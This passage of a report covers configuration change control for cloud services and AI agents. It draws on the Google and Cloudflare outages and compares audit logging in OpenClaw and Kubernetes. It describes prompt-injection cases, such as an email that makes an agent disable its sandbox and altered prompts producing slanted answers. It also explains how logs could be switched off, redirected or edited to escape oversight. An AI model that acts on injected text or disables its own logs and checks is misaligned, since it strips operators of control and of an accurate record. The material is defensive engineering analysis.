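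The new code had an emergency off switch, which Google calls a "red-button", but it lacked error handling and a feature flag. A feature flag keeps new code off until its developers enable it for a few users at a time. Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and turned off the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

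Google counted the outage as three hours, but the status updates in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) show that the last product recovered about seven and a half hours after the start. The outage affected more than 50 cloud products, along with Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar, although machines that customers were already renting kept running. Google's status page was also down, so its first public notice came about an hour late.

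Google froze changes to Service Control. It also promised to spread global data in stages, to put every change to critical programs behind a feature flag that is off by default, and to let requests through if a check like this one fails.

### Cloudflare: two outages in three weeks

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management product scores how likely each request is to come from a program. The scoring model needs a file listing the features (traits of a request) to consider. Cloudflare generates this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network.

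On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database behind the file, partly to control access more finely. A query then began to return duplicate rows, according to the company's post-mortem (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that read it had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the new file over that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting the file.

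Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, which made the fault harder to find. Every five minutes, the query could run on an updated part of the database and produce a bad file, or on an old part and produce a good one. The network kept failing and recovering, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, and everything worked by 17:06. Cloudflare's later repair plan gives the outage's length as two hours and ten minutes, which doesn't fit the times in the post-mortem. The outage was the company's worst since 2019.

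On an older version of the software, every visitor received a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots turned away real people. Customers on that version saw no errors, so an error counter would not have detected the problem there.

The second outage, on 5 December, came from an urgent security fix. A serious flaw had just come to light in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer so that its filters could catch attacks. According to Cloudflare's second post-mortem, engineers then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger buffer, and turned the tool off through a different channel that reached every server within seconds. They used a kill switch, which quickly disables a misbehaving rule. Nobody had ever applied it to this type of rule, and doing so exposed an old bug that made websites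 return errors.

The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes. Cloudflare had been reviewing the fast channel since November but had not finished making it safer.

### Cloudflare's repairs, and an outage they caused

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) promised that by the end of March 2026 the company would release settings the way it already released software. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May, a month after that deadline, that the work was complete. "In most cases", the company's internal changes now spread in stages, and software watches for problems and reverses a bad change automatically. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. More than 200 staff also practised emergency repairs in April, because in both outages Cloudflare's own security systems had kept people from the tools they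 needed.

The repair work itself caused an outage on 20 February. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an attempt to automate the risky manual job of removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The new program requested the blocks awaiting deletion but left a value empty, so the server returned every block and the program began deleting them all. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when 1,100 of 4,306 blocks had gone offline. The rest stayed online because the program worked through the list gradually.

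Restoring service took much longer, and the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes. Some customers could put their addresses back online with one click, but others had also lost the settings that linked those addresses to Cloudflare's products. Cloudflare was building a snapshot system that could have restored everything quickly, but it was not yet in use. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a system meant to improve reliability had contributed to the failure.

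Cloudflare says its new system would have prevented the 2025 outages. This is plausible because the system addresses the specific causes of those outages, but it is the company's own assessment. IBTimes Australia's *Cloudflare Down?* (September 2026) reported that one tracking service had counted 76 Cloudflare outages in 30 days, most of them presumably small, while Cloudflare said its services were operating normally.

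### How the release controls work

#### Validation before acceptance

To validate its settings, a program checks a new version before using it and keeps the old one if the check fails. In November, Cloudflare's software had a limit but no sensible way to handle a file that exceeded it. Cloudflare now checks files from its own programs as carefully as files from customers. An agent's software could easily check its configuration in the same way.

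The software also needs a rule for when no valid version is available. Google and Cloudflare often prefer to "fail open", letting traffic through without the check. This is reasonable for a quota or a bot score but would be dangerous for an agent's permission rules. An agent that can't read its rules should refuse to act until someone repairs them.

Validation catches blank fields and oversized files, but like OpenClaw's schema check, it accepts a harmful value that is correctly formatted, such as a new political instruction in a chatbot's prompt.

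#### Gradual rollout

In a gradual rollout, a change reaches a small group first, and software compares measurements such as the error rate with limits the team has set. The change moves to a larger group only if the measurements stay within those limits. Cloudflare starts software releases with its own employees, then moves to customers on free plans.

The benefit is easy to estimate. If a change breaks a share *f* of traffic for *t* minutes, the damage is equivalent to a complete outage of

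*f* × *t* minutes.

The December outage affected 28% of traffic for 25 minutes, equivalent to a complete outage of about 7 minutes. If the same change had first reached servers carrying 1% of traffic, and all of that traffic had failed for the 10 minutes it took monitoring to respond, the damage would have been equivalent to a complete outage of 6 seconds.

This assumes that the fault appears during the first stage. Google's faulty code had reached every region before it first ran, so the policy data that triggered it also needed a gradual rollout.

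Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but "rarely necessary". The main argument against gradual rollouts is that they delay urgent changes. Cloudflare sends out new bot data quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and in December it was rushing to protect customers from a published flaw.

#### Automatic rollback

Automatic rollback uses the same measurements. If they cross a limit, the software restores the last working version without waiting for a person. This works only if someone has saved that version and everything that depended on it, as the February outage showed.

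Whatever produced the bad version must also stop. Before restoring an old copy of the file in November, Cloudflare's engineers turned off the program that generated it, because a new bad file could otherwise have replaced the restored copy within minutes. An agent's operator faces the same problem after a prompt injection. If the malicious text is still in the agent's memory or in a project file, the agent may read it again and repeat the edit the operator just reversed.

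#### Two-person review

Under two-person review, one person proposes a change and another must approve it. The Grok incident shows that the live system must enforce this rule. The release software can store the approval with a hash of the exact text and refuse any text that doesn't match. Employees should have no other way to change the live prompt except an emergency route that alerts others when used.

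An agent can propose changes to its own settings for the operator to approve, which is how OpenClaw's restricted agents now work. A second model is a weak substitute for the operator, especially if it reads the same injected text. Cloudflare uses AI reviewers more cautiously, having them check code against its engineering rules and requiring an additional review by a person for anything they flag. A mistaken or manipulated AI reviewer may miss a problem, but it can't waive the ordinary review.

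#### An emergency stop that the change can't disable

Google's off switch worked, though it took 40 minutes to reach every region. Teams should still have kill switches, even though Cloudflare's set off the December outage. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) calls them valuable because complex systems will always do something their designers didn't expect. Teams should test the switch on every kind of rule it might have to disable.

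The stop control must also work when the rest of the system doesn't. In November, many customers could not log in to change their Cloudflare settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that was down. An agent's stop control has the same weakness if it is a chat command that the agent's own software handles, or a setting that the agent can edit. Ending the agent's process from outside or canceling its credentials is safer.

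### Which controls help with agents

These controls come from companies with thousands of servers, but many agents run on one person's laptop. A change can't be rolled out gradually when there is only one machine. If a prompt injection makes a coding agent turn off its approval prompts, monitoring the error rate probably won't reveal it, and the rate may even fall because fewer commands wait for an answer.

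| Control | A vendor or employer changes many agents | Someone makes one deliberate change on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Catches malformed settings | Catches only values the rules forbid |
| Gradual rollout | Limits accidents that monitoring can detect | Does almost nothing |
| Automatic rollback | Works if monitoring detects the fault | Needs a different trigger, such as an unapproved change to the file |
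| Two-person review | Works if the release software enforces it | Works if the operator must approve and the agent can't |
| Emergency stop | Works if it doesn't depend on the changed system | Works if someone notices in time |

In response to the February outage, Cloudflare plans to automatically halt changes that happen too fast or too broadly, such as many deletions in a few minutes. An agent's software could likewise pause after an unusual number of changes and ask the operator whether to continue. Like OpenClaw's rate limit, this would catch mistakes, such as an agent emptying a database, but not a single harmful change.

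### Testing a prompt that causes no errors

Grok's software did not crash on 14 May, and it returned fluent answers. A company that releases a new prompt in stages therefore needs to test what the model does rather than rely on crash reports.

The simplest version is a fixed set of questions that the company runs with the old prompt and the new one, comparing the answers. If the new prompt produces an unacceptable answer to a share *p* of all questions, and each test question is an independent sample, then *n* questions will reveal at least one with probability

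1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If Grok's changed prompt had affected a quarter of ordinary questions, 20 test questions would have revealed the fault more than 99% of the time. If a fault affects only one question in 100, 20 questions will reveal it 18% of the time, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. The test also needs a person or another program that can recognise a bad answer. Recognising one is easy when a question about baseball produces a reply about South Africa, but much harder when the reply is a slightly slanted summary of the news.

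Tests of an agent should examine its actions as well as its words. A company could give the agent a set of practice tasks in a sandbox, some containing injected instructions, and count how often it asks for approval, refuses a harmful request or contacts an unfamiliar website. Shao and colleagues ran tests of this kind on coding memory and found a large fall in refusals, which crash reports would not have shown.

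Behavioural tests work best against accidents and clumsy changes. A prompt deliberately written to misbehave only when a particular customer's name appears can pass any number of tests that omit the name, because *p* is zero for those questions. A reviewer who reads the changed lines before release might still notice the name.

Tests before release also can't show which of a live system's answers a change caused. Soon after the May incident, Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible. If xAI had stored the exact prompt used for each answer, it could have rerun the question with the old and new prompts and compared the results.

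## Recording configuration changes: OpenClaw's activity log and the Kubernetes audit log

A company that stores every version of a prompt can later see what changed and when. Finding out who was behind a change is harder with an agent, because the account that made the change may belong to someone who never wanted the change.

### What a record must contain

Suppose Priya runs an assistant for her office and asks it to summarise an email from a supplier. Hidden text in the email tells the agent to turn off its sandbox. The agent requests the change, and Priya, who is busy, approves it on her phone. A full record would look like this:

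| Field | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 September 2026, 14:02:31 UTC | Lets an investigator match the change to other events |
| Principal | The model, in a session that Priya started | Shows that Priya did not make the request herself |
| Credential | Session token 41 | Identifies the credential to cancel |
| Source | Conversation 118, after the model read email 5520 | Points to the text that may have prompted the change |
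| Setting | Sandbox for the agent "office" | Identifies the protection affected |
| Old value | On | Allows someone to restore it |
| New value | Off | Shows what the agent could do afterwards |
| Configuration version before | h₇ | Identifies the settings in force until then |
| Configuration version after | h₈ | Identifies the settings in force from then on |
| Approver | Priya, on her phone, at 14:02:24 | Shows who consented |
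| Result | Applied | Separates a change from a failed attempt |

Without the principal and the source, this would look like Priya's own decision, since she started the session and gave the approval.

The version hashes can also reveal changes that have no entry. The hash after one change should match the hash before the next. If one entry ends at h₈ and the following one starts at h₉, the settings changed in between without a record, perhaps because someone edited the file directly.

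The source is the hardest field to fill in. Software can list every text in the model's input at the time of the request, but not which of them led to the request. An investigator who suspects the email can run the model again with and without it. If the request to turn off the sandbox appears in 18 of 20 runs with the email and in none of 20 without it, the email is very likely the cause. The test requires the exact input and the same model, which the vendor may have retired by then.

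Logs should also record refused requests. If an agent asks five times to turn off its sandbox and is refused each time, its configuration hasn't changed, but the agent may have read something hostile or be stuck on a task that the sandbox blocks.

Some smaller projects already record parts of this. The threat-data program misp-workbench stores a setting's value before and after each change, such as a retention period falling from 365 days to 180. Cisco's *defenseclaw audit*, a guide to one of the company's security tools, describes a record of a saved configuration that includes snapshots from before and after the change. ClaudeScope's *Audit log* describes a tool that logs the changes it makes to Claude Code's permission rules, but not failed attempts. Each entry notes whether the change came from a graphical interface, the command line or a skill. That goes further than Claude Code, which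 doesn't record a rule's author, but it doesn't identify the person who made the change.

### What OpenClaw's activity log can answer

OpenClaw's gateway keeps an activity log by default because, as OpenClaw rightly points out, nobody can explain an incident from a log turned on afterwards. According to OpenClaw's *Audit history*, the log records identity, timing, actions, outcomes and tool names, but omits prompts, messages, tool inputs and tool results. The gateway keeps entries for 30 days, up to a maximum of 100,000 rows.

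The gateway collects eight kinds of event, according to OpenClaw: the start and finish of an agent's run, the start and finish of a tool call, and four stages in handling a message. A configuration change is not one of them. What an investigator can learn about a changed setting therefore depends on how someone changed it:

| How the setting changed | What the activity log contains |
|---|---|
| The agent used the `openclaw` tool | The tool's name, the time, the session and the outcome, but not the setting or its value |
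| The agent edited the settings file with a shell command | The same details for the shell tool, but not the command |
| An administrator's app sent `config.patch` | Nothing |
| The owner edited the file in a text editor | Nothing |

In Priya's case, the log would record that her assistant called the `openclaw` tool at 14:02 and that the call succeeded, but not that the call concerned the sandbox or that the assistant had just read an email from a supplier.

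An operator can turn on a separate record, off by default, of who started each run. It identifies people by pseudonyms and doesn't treat a paired device as a person. If a client connects with a shared password, the run isn't attributed to anyone. This record would help if several people used the same gateway, but here it would lead to Priya, who did start the run.

OpenClaw stores operators' approvals separately, also for 30 days. Someone inspecting a run can see a summary of whether a reviewer allowed or denied a request, or whether it expired. The summary leaves out the command and the reviewer's device, so it can show that a request was approved, but not whether the real reviewer or someone using a stolen credential approved it.

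The activity log can also lose entries, because the gateway queues them and carries on without waiting for the database. If the queue fills up, storage fails or the gateway crashes, some entries are lost. OpenClaw warns that "absence of a row proves nothing". Heavy use may also reduce how far back the log goes. Each tool call normally produces two entries, so an installation with 5,000 calls a day would reach 100,000 rows in ten days, after which new entries presumably replace the oldest.

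OpenClaw's *Audit records* describes an earlier version of the log, which covered only runs and tool actions and so also omitted configuration changes.

#### Traces left by the settings file

The settings file and its backups are a better source for the changed values, because an investigator can compare the backup with the current file to recover the old and new values. OpenClaw's code change *fix(config): log config overwrite audits* made the program write a warning to its ordinary log whenever it replaces an existing settings file. The warning includes the file's path, its hash before and after, the backup's name and, where available, the number of changed settings.

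This warning doesn't identify who made the change. It was meant to help trace unexpected overwrites, for which the hashes and backup are more useful. It comes from OpenClaw's own code for saving settings, so an edit in a text editor wouldn't produce it. According to OpenClaw, the gateway would still detect the edit and apply it automatically.

The warning may not last long either, because OpenClaw deletes its dated log files after 24 hours unless an operator chooses a fixed log file instead. If Priya first notices the missing sandbox two days later, the warning may be gone, while activity log records from the same time will be kept for nearly another month.

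According to OpenClaw, a client can attach a note and a conversation's identifier to a `config.patch` request. Both could help explain a legitimate change, but an attacker can write any note. The requester's identity would count as evidence only if the gateway took it from the connection and added it to the record.

An investigator may therefore be able to reconstruct Priya's case by matching the timestamps of the backup, the activity log and the conversation transcript. This takes more work than reading one entry, and it fails if any of the three is missing.

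### What Kubernetes records

In Kubernetes, changes to the system's configuration normally go through one API server, which can record each request. Its documentation defines four levels of detail:

- **None:** no entry.
- **Metadata:** who made the request, when, what they did and to which object.
- **Request:** the metadata and the contents of the request.
- **RequestResponse:** all of this and the server's reply.

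At the Request level, the entry for a changed setting includes the new value, because the client had to send it. If the client sent only the changed field, the old value is missing, and a reader has to find it in an earlier entry or a backup. The entry also contains the user's name and groups, the client's network address and the result.

When one account acts for another, which Kubernetes calls impersonation, Kubernetes can record both identities. An agent's log could do the same, listing the model as the requester and Priya as the person it acts for. Readers could then distinguish the model's requests from Priya's own and still see whom the model was acting for.

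Measured against Priya's record, the two logs compare as follows:

| Field | OpenClaw's activity log, if the agent used a tool | Kubernetes at the Request level |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Yes | Yes |
| Principal | The agent and session, with the person in an optional record | The user, and the account it acts as, if different |
| Credential | No | For some types of credential |
| Source | The session, but not the text | The network address and client program, but not the text |
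| Setting | No | Yes |
| Old value | No | Usually not |
| New value | No | Yes |
| Configuration versions | No | The earlier version, if the client sent it |
| Approver | In a separate record, without a name | No |
| Result | Yes | Yes |

The Kubernetes audit log is clearly better than OpenClaw's activity log at recording what changed. It can't identify the text that led an agent to make a request because Kubernetes, like the other older systems, was designed on the assumption that a request reflects its sender's wishes.

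Administrators choose the levels in a policy file that the API server reads at startup. The server checks the rules in order and uses the first that matches. Without a policy file it records nothing, so OpenClaw has the safer default. But a Kubernetes client can't switch the log off through the API, whereas an OpenClaw administrator can. Kubernetes 1.19 removed an experimental feature for choosing audit destinations through the API.

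### Secrets and private messages

A complete record of configuration changes would be dangerous to keep because anyone who could read the log could read the private information in it. In Priya's case, that would include the supplier's email. If someone changed a password, the log would contain both the old and new passwords. The example policy in the Kubernetes documentation deals with this by recording requests for Secrets only at the Metadata level.

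The simplest compromise is to store the names of changed settings without their values. This works well for passwords, since an investigator rarely needs to know the password itself, but knowing that someone changed an allowlist is of little use without knowing whom they added.

If a log stores hashes instead of the values themselves, an investigator can still check whether two values match. A hash hides a long random password well but barely hides "on" or "off", because a reader can hash both words and see which one matches. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key, prevents this if the reader doesn't have the key. OpenClaw uses keyed hashes for account and message identifiers but keeps the key in the same database as the log. The project acknowledges that anyone who can read the database can therefore test guesses against the hashes.

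Redaction removes text that matches certain patterns, such as the usual form of an access token. OpenClaw always redacts its logs and transcripts, but it calls the pattern matching "best-effort", and a secret in an unusual format can get through. The patterns are settings, so someone who can change the configuration could widen them to hide evidence.

The audit logs Anthropic provides to organisations identify chats and projects by number, without titles or text, so someone checking for unusual activity doesn't need to read everyone's chats. An exported log covers the past 180 days. The organisation's primary owners can export the conversations separately.

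Agent software could combine these methods, because the settings that matter most for safety are often not secret. It could record the sandbox, the approval rules and the list of permitted commands in full. For a password, it could store only the setting's name and a keyed hash. Developers could mark the secret settings in the schema, much as NETCONF's developers mark sensitive ones. For the supplier's email, the record could contain an identifier and a hash, while the text stays in a separate store with fewer readers. Deleting that text sooner protects the supplier's privacy, but afterwards nobody can rerun the model to test whether the email caused the change.

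### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The switch for OpenClaw's activity log is in the same configuration as the sandbox and the approval rules, so someone with full access to those settings can turn off the log before changing them. According to one official copy of the documentation, turning it off requires a restart to take effect, while according to the other, collection stops immediately. In both, turning the log back on doesn't fill the gap. Because the log doesn't record configuration changes, someone reading it later can't easily tell a deliberate gap from a period with no activity.

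A log can keep running while its entries go to the wrong place. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* lists telemetry addresses, where a program sends its records and measurements, among the settings that a prompt-injected model could change before OpenClaw adopted its allowlist. Before version 2026.2.12, a different flaw let an authenticated client make the gateway write conversation transcript records to any location on its own machine, according to GitLab's *GHSA-64qx-vpxx-mvqf* (2026).

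As with the Darwin Gödel Machine's evaluator, the agent must not be able to edit the code and settings that produce the records. A copy of the log on another machine gives further protection. The gateway sends each entry there immediately, using a credential that can add entries but can't change or delete them. Someone who takes over the gateway at 14:02 can send false entries but can't remove an entry sent at 14:01.

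An append-only file on the same machine is weaker because someone else can still edit it, even if the program writing it only adds lines. Apache SkyWalking's *audit*, which documents one such file, recommends storage that outlasts the software's container. This keeps a restart from erasing the record, but doesn't stop a person with access to the storage from doing so.

Hashes can make such edits detectable. If eᵢ is an entry and cᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous one, the software calculates

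cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Changing an old entry then changes every later hash. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate all the hashes, so the operator needs to keep a recent hash somewhere else or use a secret key. Bernstein, a tool for running agents, keeps its signing key outside the log's folder so that access to the log doesn't give access to the key. A separate folder may not be enough against an agent with an unrestricted shell, which may be able to read both folders if they belong to the same account.

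None of this helps if the gateway stops sending. The gateway should therefore send a signal every minute or so, and the receiving machine should alert someone when the signal doesn't arrive. The receiver's address must also be stored outside the configuration the agent can change.

The software should record each configuration change before applying it, and refuse the change if it can't save the record. Kubernetes has a similar strict mode, which rejects a request if the server fails to log its arrival. OpenClaw never delays a run for its activity log, which is sensible when an agent makes thousands of tool calls. Configuration changes are much rarer, so waiting for the record adds little delay. However, a full disk could prevent the operator from changing the setting that would fix it, so there has to be an emergency way to make changes that the agent can't use.

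For a complete archive, OpenClaw recommends using an external system that collects data from OpenClaw's telemetry export or from tools for each messaging service. The telemetry export is off by default.

Before version 2026.2.13, OpenClaw copied some text from unauthenticated clients into its logs without cleaning it or limiting its length. GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) warns that this text could act as a prompt injection if an AI model later read the log. An investigator's model should therefore have no power to change the system it is investigating.

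### What the EU, OWASP and NIST require

The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Most coding agents and personal assistants fall outside this class. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. The provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so OpenClaw's 30-day retention period would be too short.

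These duties do not apply yet. An amendment described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

A substantial modification is a change, made after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or change its intended purpose. Giving a recruitment agent a new colour theme would not qualify, but turning off the human approval that the assessment relied on probably would. An organisation that turned it off would take on the provider's legal duties.

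The definition doesn't address a change that an agent makes because of injected text. The Act assigns duties to people and organisations, so a court would have to decide whether the organisation had made the modification or merely failed to prevent it. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. A provider could use this exemption by listing in advance the settings that an agent may alter, a limit much like Zhang and Zhang's fixed ceiling.

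OWASP gives more direct, though voluntary, advice in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025). It recommends that changes to an agent's goals go through configuration management and human approval, and that operators keep signed, unalterable logs of agents' actions and tool calls.

In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to connect an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, sets no requirements. NIST's older catalogue of security controls, *SP 800-53*, applies to US federal systems and requires audit records to establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and the identities involved. For systems above the lowest risk level, it also requires records of controlled configuration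 changes.

None of these documents requires a record to link a changed setting to the text the model had read beforehand. The AI Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. A recruiter could therefore keep six months of logs and still be unable to tell whether an employee turned off the approval prompts or the model did so because of text in an applicant's CV.
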